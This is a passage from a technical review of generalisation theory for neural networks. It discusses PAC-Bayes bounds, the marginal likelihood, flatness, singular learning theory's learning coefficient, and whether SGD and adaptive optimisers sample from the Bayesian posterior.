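where L(h) is the true loss and r can take whatever value makes the right-hand side smallest. The guarantee improves as the volume of networks that fit about as well as h, or better, increases.

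Maurer sees this as support for flat minima, because wide valleys add volume. But the bound depends only on the total volume, and many narrow valleys could contribute as much as one wide one. A network in a narrow valley gets the same guarantee as one in a wide valley with the same loss, although samples from the Gibbs posterior rarely land in the narrow valley. Changing the coordinates of weight space doesn't affect the bound, because the prior changes with them.

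For a dataset like MNIST, with 10,000 examples and β = 100,000, Maurer estimates that explaining a test error of around 1% requires V(0.001) to be about e⁻¹⁰⁰, or 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which he finds reassuringly modest. But the two-class MNIST bound above corresponds to a P(S) of about 10⁻⁶²⁰. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since V(0.001) allows ten training errors and P(S) allows none, but the difference is large enough to doubt that the requirement is met. Random sampling cannot settle the question, because even 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ is far too small to measure that way.

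### Measuring volume by adding noise

A standard identity from statistical physics gives another way to estimate such volumes. If Z(β) is the average of exp(−βL̂) over random weights, then

ln 1/Z(β) = ∫₀^β (average training loss at inverse temperature t) dt.

The right-hand side is the area under a curve of training loss against inverse temperature. When the loss is the classification error, Z(β) approaches P(S) as β grows, so the area approaches ln 1/P(S). Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2026), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, use the area A in a PAC-Bayes bound. If the network has no training errors, its true error is at most

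2[A + ln(2√m/δ)] / m.

A network can eventually fit both real and random labels, so its final training error does not distinguish them. But with real labels the error falls while there is still a lot of noise, which makes the area smaller. On 8,000 MNIST images in two classes, the training error fell from 50% to 17% by β = 500 and to 10% by β = 1,000. With random labels, the error did not reach 10% until about β = 64,000.

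To estimate the curve, Maurer and colleagues used Langevin methods, which add random noise to each gradient step and approximately sample from the Gibbs posterior. A rigorous bound would have to include the error of this approximation. Including it would require step sizes of about 10⁻⁷ for their smallest network (392,500 weights), even under generous assumptions, so they used larger steps and a heuristic correction.

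The correction uses random labels, for which the true error on a two-class task is known to be 50%. It multiplies the random-label area by the smallest factor that keeps the bound at or above 50%, then applies the same factor to the area for the real labels. With 8,000 training examples, the factor was 0.77 on MNIST and 0.89 on CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell animals from vehicles. The corrected bounds were close to the test error and were not below it in any case tested.

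Both factors are below 1, so the correction lowers the bound. The correction assumes that sampling errors affect real and random labels in the same proportion, and that the exact bound would be tight for random labels. If either assumption fails, the corrected figure could be too low, so it is better seen as a prediction that has worked so far than as a guarantee.

On the full ten-class MNIST task, they report a bound of 24.7% for a fully connected network with a test error of 3.4%, and 20.3% for a convolutional network with a test error of 1.8%. The best earlier bounds they compare with, which also used a prior chosen without the data, were 31.6% and 21.7%. Those bounds required a special training objective and applied to networks with higher test errors, but did not depend on a heuristic correction.

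### The same number for every optimiser

Many measures of generalisation change dramatically with the optimiser, even when accuracy does not. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call such measures fragile. One example is the path norm, the combined size of the products of weights along all routes through a network. Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with training sets of different sizes. With SGD and momentum at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 10⁵ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same rate, it was around 0.1 and did not change in a consistent direction. Lowering Adam's rate to 0.001 raised the path norm to between 10⁵ and 10⁶ on small training sets, but the test error barely changed.

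Other measures failed differently. A PAC-Bayes measure based on the distance of the weights from zero was less sensitive to the optimiser, but was almost the same for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some of the tightest PAC-Bayes bounds are computed after compressing the network. In these, the KL divergence hardly changed with training set size, and most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error.

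The marginal-likelihood bound ranked the three datasets correctly, followed their learning curves and rose smoothly as Zhang and Louis randomised more of the labels. It gives the same value for every optimiser, learning rate and batch size, because P(S) depends only on the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the data. When Mingard and colleagues raised the batch size, the error more than doubled, but the bound would not have changed. Zhang and Louis regard this insensitivity as both a strength and a limitation, and propose the bound as a reference for testing other measures.

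Putting the optimiser into the bound does not solve the problem. Let Q be the distribution of functions that an optimiser finds, all of which fit the training set, and let P_B be the distribution that guess and check samples from. Because P_B is P(f)/P(S) for every function that fits,

KL(Q‖P) = ln 1/P(S) + KL(Q‖P_B).

The last term is never negative, so among methods that fit the data perfectly, guess and check always has the best PAC-Bayes bound. If an optimiser samples from only a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ share of the volume that fits, the term adds 230 nats. With 10,000 examples, this raises a low bound by about two percentage points, even if the functions in that share generalise better. SGD clearly beat random networks in Peleg and Hein's experiments, yet a bound of this kind would be worse for SGD.

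A different prior could remove this penalty. Valle-Pérez and Louis show that, for the single-function bound, the best P is the distribution of functions that the algorithm itself produces, averaged over the tasks and training sets one expects. The bound would then depend on how often the optimiser finds a function instead of on the function's volume. Estimating those frequencies directly would mean training networks on a great many datasets and counting how often each function appears, which is feasible only for very small problems.

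## Attempts to join flatness, volume and the optimiser in one theory

The bounds built on flatness and those built on volume both come from one integral,

Z = ∫ exp(−nL(w)) p(w) dw,

where L is the average training loss over n examples and p is the prior. This is the evidence, or marginal likelihood. With cross-entropy, exp(−nL(w)) is the probability that a network gives to all the training labels together, so Z is that probability averaged over random weights. If the loss is zero for networks that fit the training set and infinite for all others, Z is P(S).

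### The evidence around one minimum

David MacKay first used the evidence to compare neural networks in 1992. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used a Gaussian approximation to connect it with flatness. Let the prior be a Gaussian with centre w₀ and variance s² for every weight, and let w* be the point that minimises nL(w) + ‖w − w₀‖²/2s². Moving a distance x from w* in a direction with curvature c raises this sum by about ½(nc + 1/s²)x². The integral along that direction is therefore

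∫ exp[−½(nc + 1/s²)x²] dx / √(2πs²) = 1/√(1 + ns²c).

Multiplying these factors over all directions and taking minus the logarithm gives

−ln Z ≈ nL(w*) + ‖w* − w₀‖²/2s² + ½ Σ ln(1 + ns²cᵢ).

With t = n, Catoni's bound for the best Gaussian cloud gave the same curvature and distance terms as the evidence, divided by n. So the flatness bound and the evidence are the same calculation for a single minimum.

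All the curvatures count. With n = 10,000 and s = 0.1, one very steep direction with a curvature of 10,000 adds 6.9 nats. A million nearly flat directions with a curvature of 0.0001 together add 4,975 nats, which can't be inferred from the largest curvature. Smith and Le describe the product of the factors 1/√(1 + ns²cᵢ) as roughly the fraction of the prior that is consistent with the data. Flatness measured this way is a local volume, and the full evidence is the sum of the contributions from all the minima.

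Smith and Le also use the evidence to answer Dinh and colleagues' rescaling objection. A change of units alters the curvatures, but the prior variance changes to compensate, so the products s²cᵢ stay the same. This argument does not quite cover the two-weight network, because (1, 1) and (1000, 0.001) are different points under the same prior. With s = 1 and a prior centred on zero, the distance term is 1 nat at the first point and 500,000 at the second, so the sharp copy contributes almost nothing to the function's volume.

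They tested the evidence on a logistic regression with 785 parameters and 800 images of the digits 0 and 1, comparing it with a null model that gives both digits equal probability. With random labels, the evidence favoured the null model at every strength of regularisation, and so at every width of the prior. With real labels, the evidence was highest at the strength that gave the lowest loss on new images. But when regularisation was weak, the evidence favoured the null model even though the classifier labelled new images accurately. The classifier was overconfident, which raised its loss on new images, and the evidence followed that loss rather than the error rate.

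### Minima with directions of zero curvature

Trained networks have many directions of zero curvature, for example along rescaling symmetries. The Gaussian formula adds ln 1 = 0 for each such direction, as if the weights could move freely across the whole width of the prior. That assumption is wrong if the valley bends or if the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, as with the loss w⁴, which has zero curvature at its minimum but still confines w.

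Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed, replaces curvature with a rate at which volume shrinks. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the definition. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of weights whose expected loss on fresh data is within ε of the best possible. As ε approaches zero,

V(ε) ≈ C ε^λ [ln(1/ε)]^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In a quadratic bowl with N weights, the region has a radius proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(N/2) and λ = N/2. For the loss w⁴, the region has width 2ε^(1/4), so λ = ¼.

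Watanabe proved that, when the model can represent the true function exactly and under some technical conditions,

−ln Z = nL₀ + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term,

where L₀ is the training loss of the true function. Statisticians call −ln Z the free energy. With n = 10,000, the λ ln n term for the loss w⁴ is 2.3 nats. Counting parameters, as the classical formula does, would give 4.6, and the Gaussian formula would give zero.

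Levine's example with two weights shows how much volume a singular minimum can have. The loss a²b² is zero on both axes. If a and b are uniform between −1 and 1, 5.6% of settings have a loss below 0.0001, compared with 0.008% for the bowl a² + b². The learning coefficient is ½ for a²b² and 1 for the bowl, and the multiplicity m for a²b² is 2.

Simple targets tend to have smaller learning coefficients (λ). *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (Wang and Yang, 2026) shows this for matrix completion. Suppose a model represents a 100 × 100 matrix as the product of a 100 × 10 matrix and a 10 × 100 one. It has 2,000 weights, so taking half the parameter count would give a λ of 1,000. The paper's formula gives 950 if the true matrix has rank 10 and 582 if it has rank 2. For a ReLU network that can represent the true function, λ is at most half the number of weights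 in the smallest network that computes that function, however large the trained network is. The smallest network has the same role as the teacher in the theorem of Buzaglo and colleagues.

In Watanabe's theory, predictions averaged over the posterior have an expected error of about λ/n, measured as a KL divergence from the truth. Wang and Yang turn this into a PAC-Bayes bound for the Gibbs posterior at finite n, with λ ln n as the leading term, but the bound also contains a constant. In the matrix example, where λ is 582, the leading term is only about 5,000 with 5,000 measurements, while their estimate of the constant is of order 20,000 times a logarithm. The leading term would not reach even 20,000 until n was around 10¹⁵. So λ describes how the bound behaves as data accumulate, but it may be a poor guide to the bound's value for any dataset of ordinary size.

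The local learning coefficient, λ, is the same exponent measured around one solution. It gives a local version of the free energy, nL + λ ln n. Suppose region A has an average loss 0.01 higher than region B, but a coefficient 100 lower. Ignoring constant terms, the posterior favours A up to about 117,000 examples, and B after that. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that solutions trained on more data lie in smaller regions. The constant terms include the prior's contribution, and *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that they can matter a lot when n is small.

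To estimate λ, researchers start at a trained network and run gradient descent with added noise at an inverse temperature of 1/ln n. The average of nL then exceeds its minimum by about λ ln n. These estimates are usually below N/2, but Scherlis and Belrose found that the local volume of Pythia 31M shrank as if λ were exactly N/2. They suggest this is because they measured changes in behaviour instead of loss, or because they used a Gaussian prior. Their method of moving outwards in random straight lines may also contribute, since almost every random line runs partly along some curved direction.

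### Why a fixed prior gives the optimiser no credit

So far the theory concerns random sampling, and the optimiser has yet to enter. For networks that fit the training data perfectly, the KL divergence of an optimiser's distribution Q from the prior is ln 1/P(S) plus its divergence from the posterior that guess and check samples from. A similar identity holds for networks with some training loss. Let q(w) be the density of Q, and let G be the Gibbs posterior, with density g(w) = exp(−nL(w))p(w)/Z. At every point that Q can reach,

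ln [q(w)/p(w)] = ln [q(w)/g(w)] − nL(w) − ln Z.

Averaging over Q gives

nL(Q) + KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖G) − ln Z.

The last term is the same for every optimiser, and any departure from the posterior raises the total, even one that improves test accuracy. An optimiser that misses half of the volume that fits the data, but samples fairly from the rest, adds only ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the total. The problem becomes serious when the optimiser mostly finds solutions that occupy a tiny fraction of that volume.

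Scherlis and Belrose write the optimiser's influence in a form that experiments could measure. For two low-loss regions A and B,

ln [Q(A)/Q(B)] = ln [P(A)/P(B)] + ln [d(A)/d(B)],

where d(A) = Q(A)/P(A) is the factor by which training raises the chance of landing in A. Before training, the second term is zero. One version of their volume hypothesis is that the first term is still the larger one at the end. This could turn out to be false for particular regions, such as those containing networks with high and low test accuracy, so it is a real prediction.

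### SGD as a posterior sampler

The simplest way to complete the theory would be to show that SGD samples from the posterior. In a linear model with squared error and more weights than examples, plain gradient descent moves the starting weights to the nearest perfect fit. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight, the end points follow the posterior exactly.

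When the prior variances are unequal, gradient descent and the posterior have different averages. Suppose the data require w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the prior has mean zero and variances of 1 and 4. Gradient descent changes both weights equally and ends on average at (1, 1), while the posterior average is (0.4, 1.6). *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization* (2025) gives a related result for linear models that learn a Gaussian distribution over weights: SGD started at the prior chooses the zero-error distribution closest to the prior in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. The posterior is the closest in KL divergence, by the identity above.

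Noise makes the comparison harder. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, studied SGD with a constant learning rate η and batch size B in a quadratic bowl with Hessian H. If the gradient noise from one example has covariance C, the weights settle into a Gaussian cloud whose covariance Σ satisfies

ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C.

The posterior has covariance H⁻¹/n, which is wide in flat directions and narrow in steep ones. If the gradient noise is equally strong in all directions, the covariance Σ of the optimiser's iterates has the same shape, and the right learning rate makes it equal to the posterior covariance. But in neural networks the noise is stronger in steep directions. If the noise covariance C equals H, the iterates have the same variance, η/(2B), in every direction, as Jastrzębski and colleagues calculated.

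In a model where half the weights have curvature 100 and half have curvature 1, SGD's distribution over weights is 1.4 times as wide as the posterior in the steep directions and one-seventh as wide in the flat ones, even at the best learning rate. Its KL divergence from the posterior is 0.81 nats per weight, or 810,000 nats for a million weights. That would make a PAC-Bayes bound useless at ordinary dataset sizes, even if every network drawn from either distribution gave the same labels.

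Mandt and colleagues proved that multiplying each gradient by a suitable multiple of C⁻¹, the inverse of the gradient-noise covariance, makes SGD sample from the exact posterior. In their experiments on linear and logistic regression, the measured distributions of SGD's parameter values closely matched the theory. The proof requires positive curvature in every direction, so it does not cover singular minima. It also describes only the spread around one minimum and does not determine which minimum training reaches.

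Smith and Le gave a looser argument for how the optimiser chooses between minima. The gradient drives the weights towards deep minima and noise drives them towards broad ones, so an intermediate level of noise should give the highest evidence and the best test accuracy. Because the noise depends on ηn/B, the best batch size B should be proportional to both the learning rate η and the number of training examples n. They trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 MNIST images and found that accuracy peaked clearly at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude. With larger training sets, it also grew in proportion to n once n passed about 20,000.

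These experiments confirm how the noise scales, but Smith and Le could not compute the evidence for networks of this kind. Any theory in which an intermediate noise level is best would predict the same peak and the same scaling.

In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) tried to extend the argument to singular minima. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, where SGD can reach only some of the low-loss weights. The local learning coefficient describes how much low-loss space lies nearby, and a second exponent describes how much of it SGD covers over time. Near a given solution, the long-run density of the weights is proportional to exp(−L/D), where D depends on both exponents. This density is a posterior at a different temperature, adjusted for which weights SGD can reach.

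Hennick and De Baerdemacker's model predicts that the weights should move more slowly late in training than in ordinary diffusion, and they observed this in several networks. The match with the posterior is less secure because it depends on their argument that, with large batches and long training, the single number D can replace the full pattern of noise across directions. That replacement removes the unevenness in the noise that spoils the match in Mandt and colleagues' analysis. The result is also local, so it does not give the probability of reaching one region rather than another.

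### Do adaptive optimisers undo the architecture's bias?

Scherlis and Belrose suggest that Adam partly undoes the advantage of simple functions because it roughly approximates natural gradient descent, which measures the length of a step by how much the step changes the network's outputs. Even with exact natural gradient descent, the starting function would still come from random weights, so some of the architecture's bias would survive.

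Mandt and colleagues' theory suggests the opposite. AdaGrad and RMSprop, which are related to Adam, divide each gradient by roughly the square root of its noise variance, which is a step towards the exact correction C⁻¹. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, this kind of scaling reduces the divergence from the posterior from 0.81 to 0.28 nats per weight, so by this measure adaptive optimisers sample more faithfully than SGD. The two claims can both be true, because Mandt and colleagues describe the spread within one basin, while Scherlis and Belrose are concerned with which basin training reaches.

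Scherlis and Belrose did not test their suggestion. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) supports the first half, that Adam has a weaker preference for simple functions. Two-layer ReLU networks trained with gradient descent on clusters of points learned a straight boundary between the classes, while those trained with Adam learned a curved one. But the curved boundary was closer to the best possible one, and Adam had higher test accuracy. A weaker preference for simple functions should reduce accuracy only when the target is simple. Training networks with both optimisers on the seven-bit problem, with targets of increasing complexity, would test this directly. If the suggestion is right, SGD should generalise better than Adam on simple targets but not on complex ones.

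### Counting behaviours instead of weights

Some of the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound has nothing to do with what a network predicts. Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, separate this part exactly. They group together all weights that produce the same behaviour k, meaning the same predictions on every input. If π_Q and π_P are the distributions over behaviours that result from Q and P, then

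KL(Q‖P) = KL(π_Q‖π_P) + average of KL(Q(·|k)‖P(·|k)),

where the average is over behaviours drawn from π_Q. The second term measures how differently Q and P choose among weights with the same behaviour. Since the true error depends only on behaviour, the standard theorem still holds with the first term alone.

Swapping hidden units is a simple case. A layer of h units has h! equivalent arrangements. If the prior treats them all alike and Q concentrates on one, the second term is about ln(h!), or 3,242 nats for 600 units. With 55,000 examples and no training errors, removing this term would improve the guarantee by up to six percentage points. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds would gain less, because they centred the prior on the starting weights, so it already favours one arrangement.

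Behaviour-space bounds also remove the huge penalty for the shape of SGD's cloud of networks, to the extent that those networks behave identically. They do not solve the problem with the optimiser, because the first term still rises if the optimiser prefers better functions than random sampling finds.

Honavar and colleagues say that their result interprets the existing theorem and is not a new inequality. They also say it does not show that having many equivalent weights causes good generalisation. The result does not predict which behaviours an optimiser will find. It also requires exact equivalence, so two networks are counted as having different behaviours if they differ even slightly on a single input.

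### Priors that reflect the algorithm

The remaining option is to change the prior. Suppose that, whatever the task, an optimiser's final weights lie in a set that makes up 10⁻¹⁰⁰ of the usual prior. Suppose also that 10⁻⁵⁵⁰ of the weights in that set fit 10,000 training images, compared with 10⁻⁶²⁰ of all weights, and that the optimiser samples evenly from the weights in the set that fit. Ignoring small terms, the bound for guess and check is 13.3%. The optimiser's bound is 13.9% with the usual prior and 11.9% with a prior restricted to the set. The restricted prior gives a lower bound than guess and check because weights in the set are more likely to fit the data.

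As with the single-function bound of Valle-Pérez and Louis, the best prior is the average of the distributions that the algorithm produces, taken here over possible training sets. The remaining KL divergence is the mutual information between the training set and the final weights, which measures how much information the weights contain about the particular examples. A preference that the algorithm shows on every dataset therefore adds nothing to the KL divergence. Estimating that average is impractical for large networks, and other approaches avoid it. *Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (2025) places the prior and Q on the algorithm's random choices of training examples. Ordinary SGD chooses them uniformly, so its KL divergence from a uniform prior is zero, and the guarantee depends on stability, which is how little the result changes when one training example changes.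 *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) derives a stability bound that falls as 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the PAC-Bayes bounds it considers. Such bounds depend on the optimiser but no longer involve volume.

In *Flatness-Aware Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Bruno, Hwang and colleagues (2026) instead designed an optimiser whose long-run distribution they could write down. Each step uses the gradient at a randomly shifted point and adds further noise to the update. Averaging over shifts of spread σ adds about (σ²/2) Σ λᵢ to the loss, where λᵢ are the curvatures, so the algorithm approximately samples from a Gibbs distribution tilted towards flat regions. Bruno and colleagues prove this for smooth losses, and report that the method matches or outperforms other optimisers on standard benchmarks. With a fixed prior, the tilt still raises the PAC-Bayes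 bound. Tilting the prior in the same way isn't allowed, because the curvatures depend on the training data.

Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct measurement for ordinary optimisers. They would estimate the volume of all the starting weights from which training leads to the same behaviour, instead of the volume around the trained network. The first volume is almost exactly the probability that training produces that behaviour, and comparing it with the second would show how much the optimiser adds. They think the derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights might make this estimate possible, but have not yet tried it.
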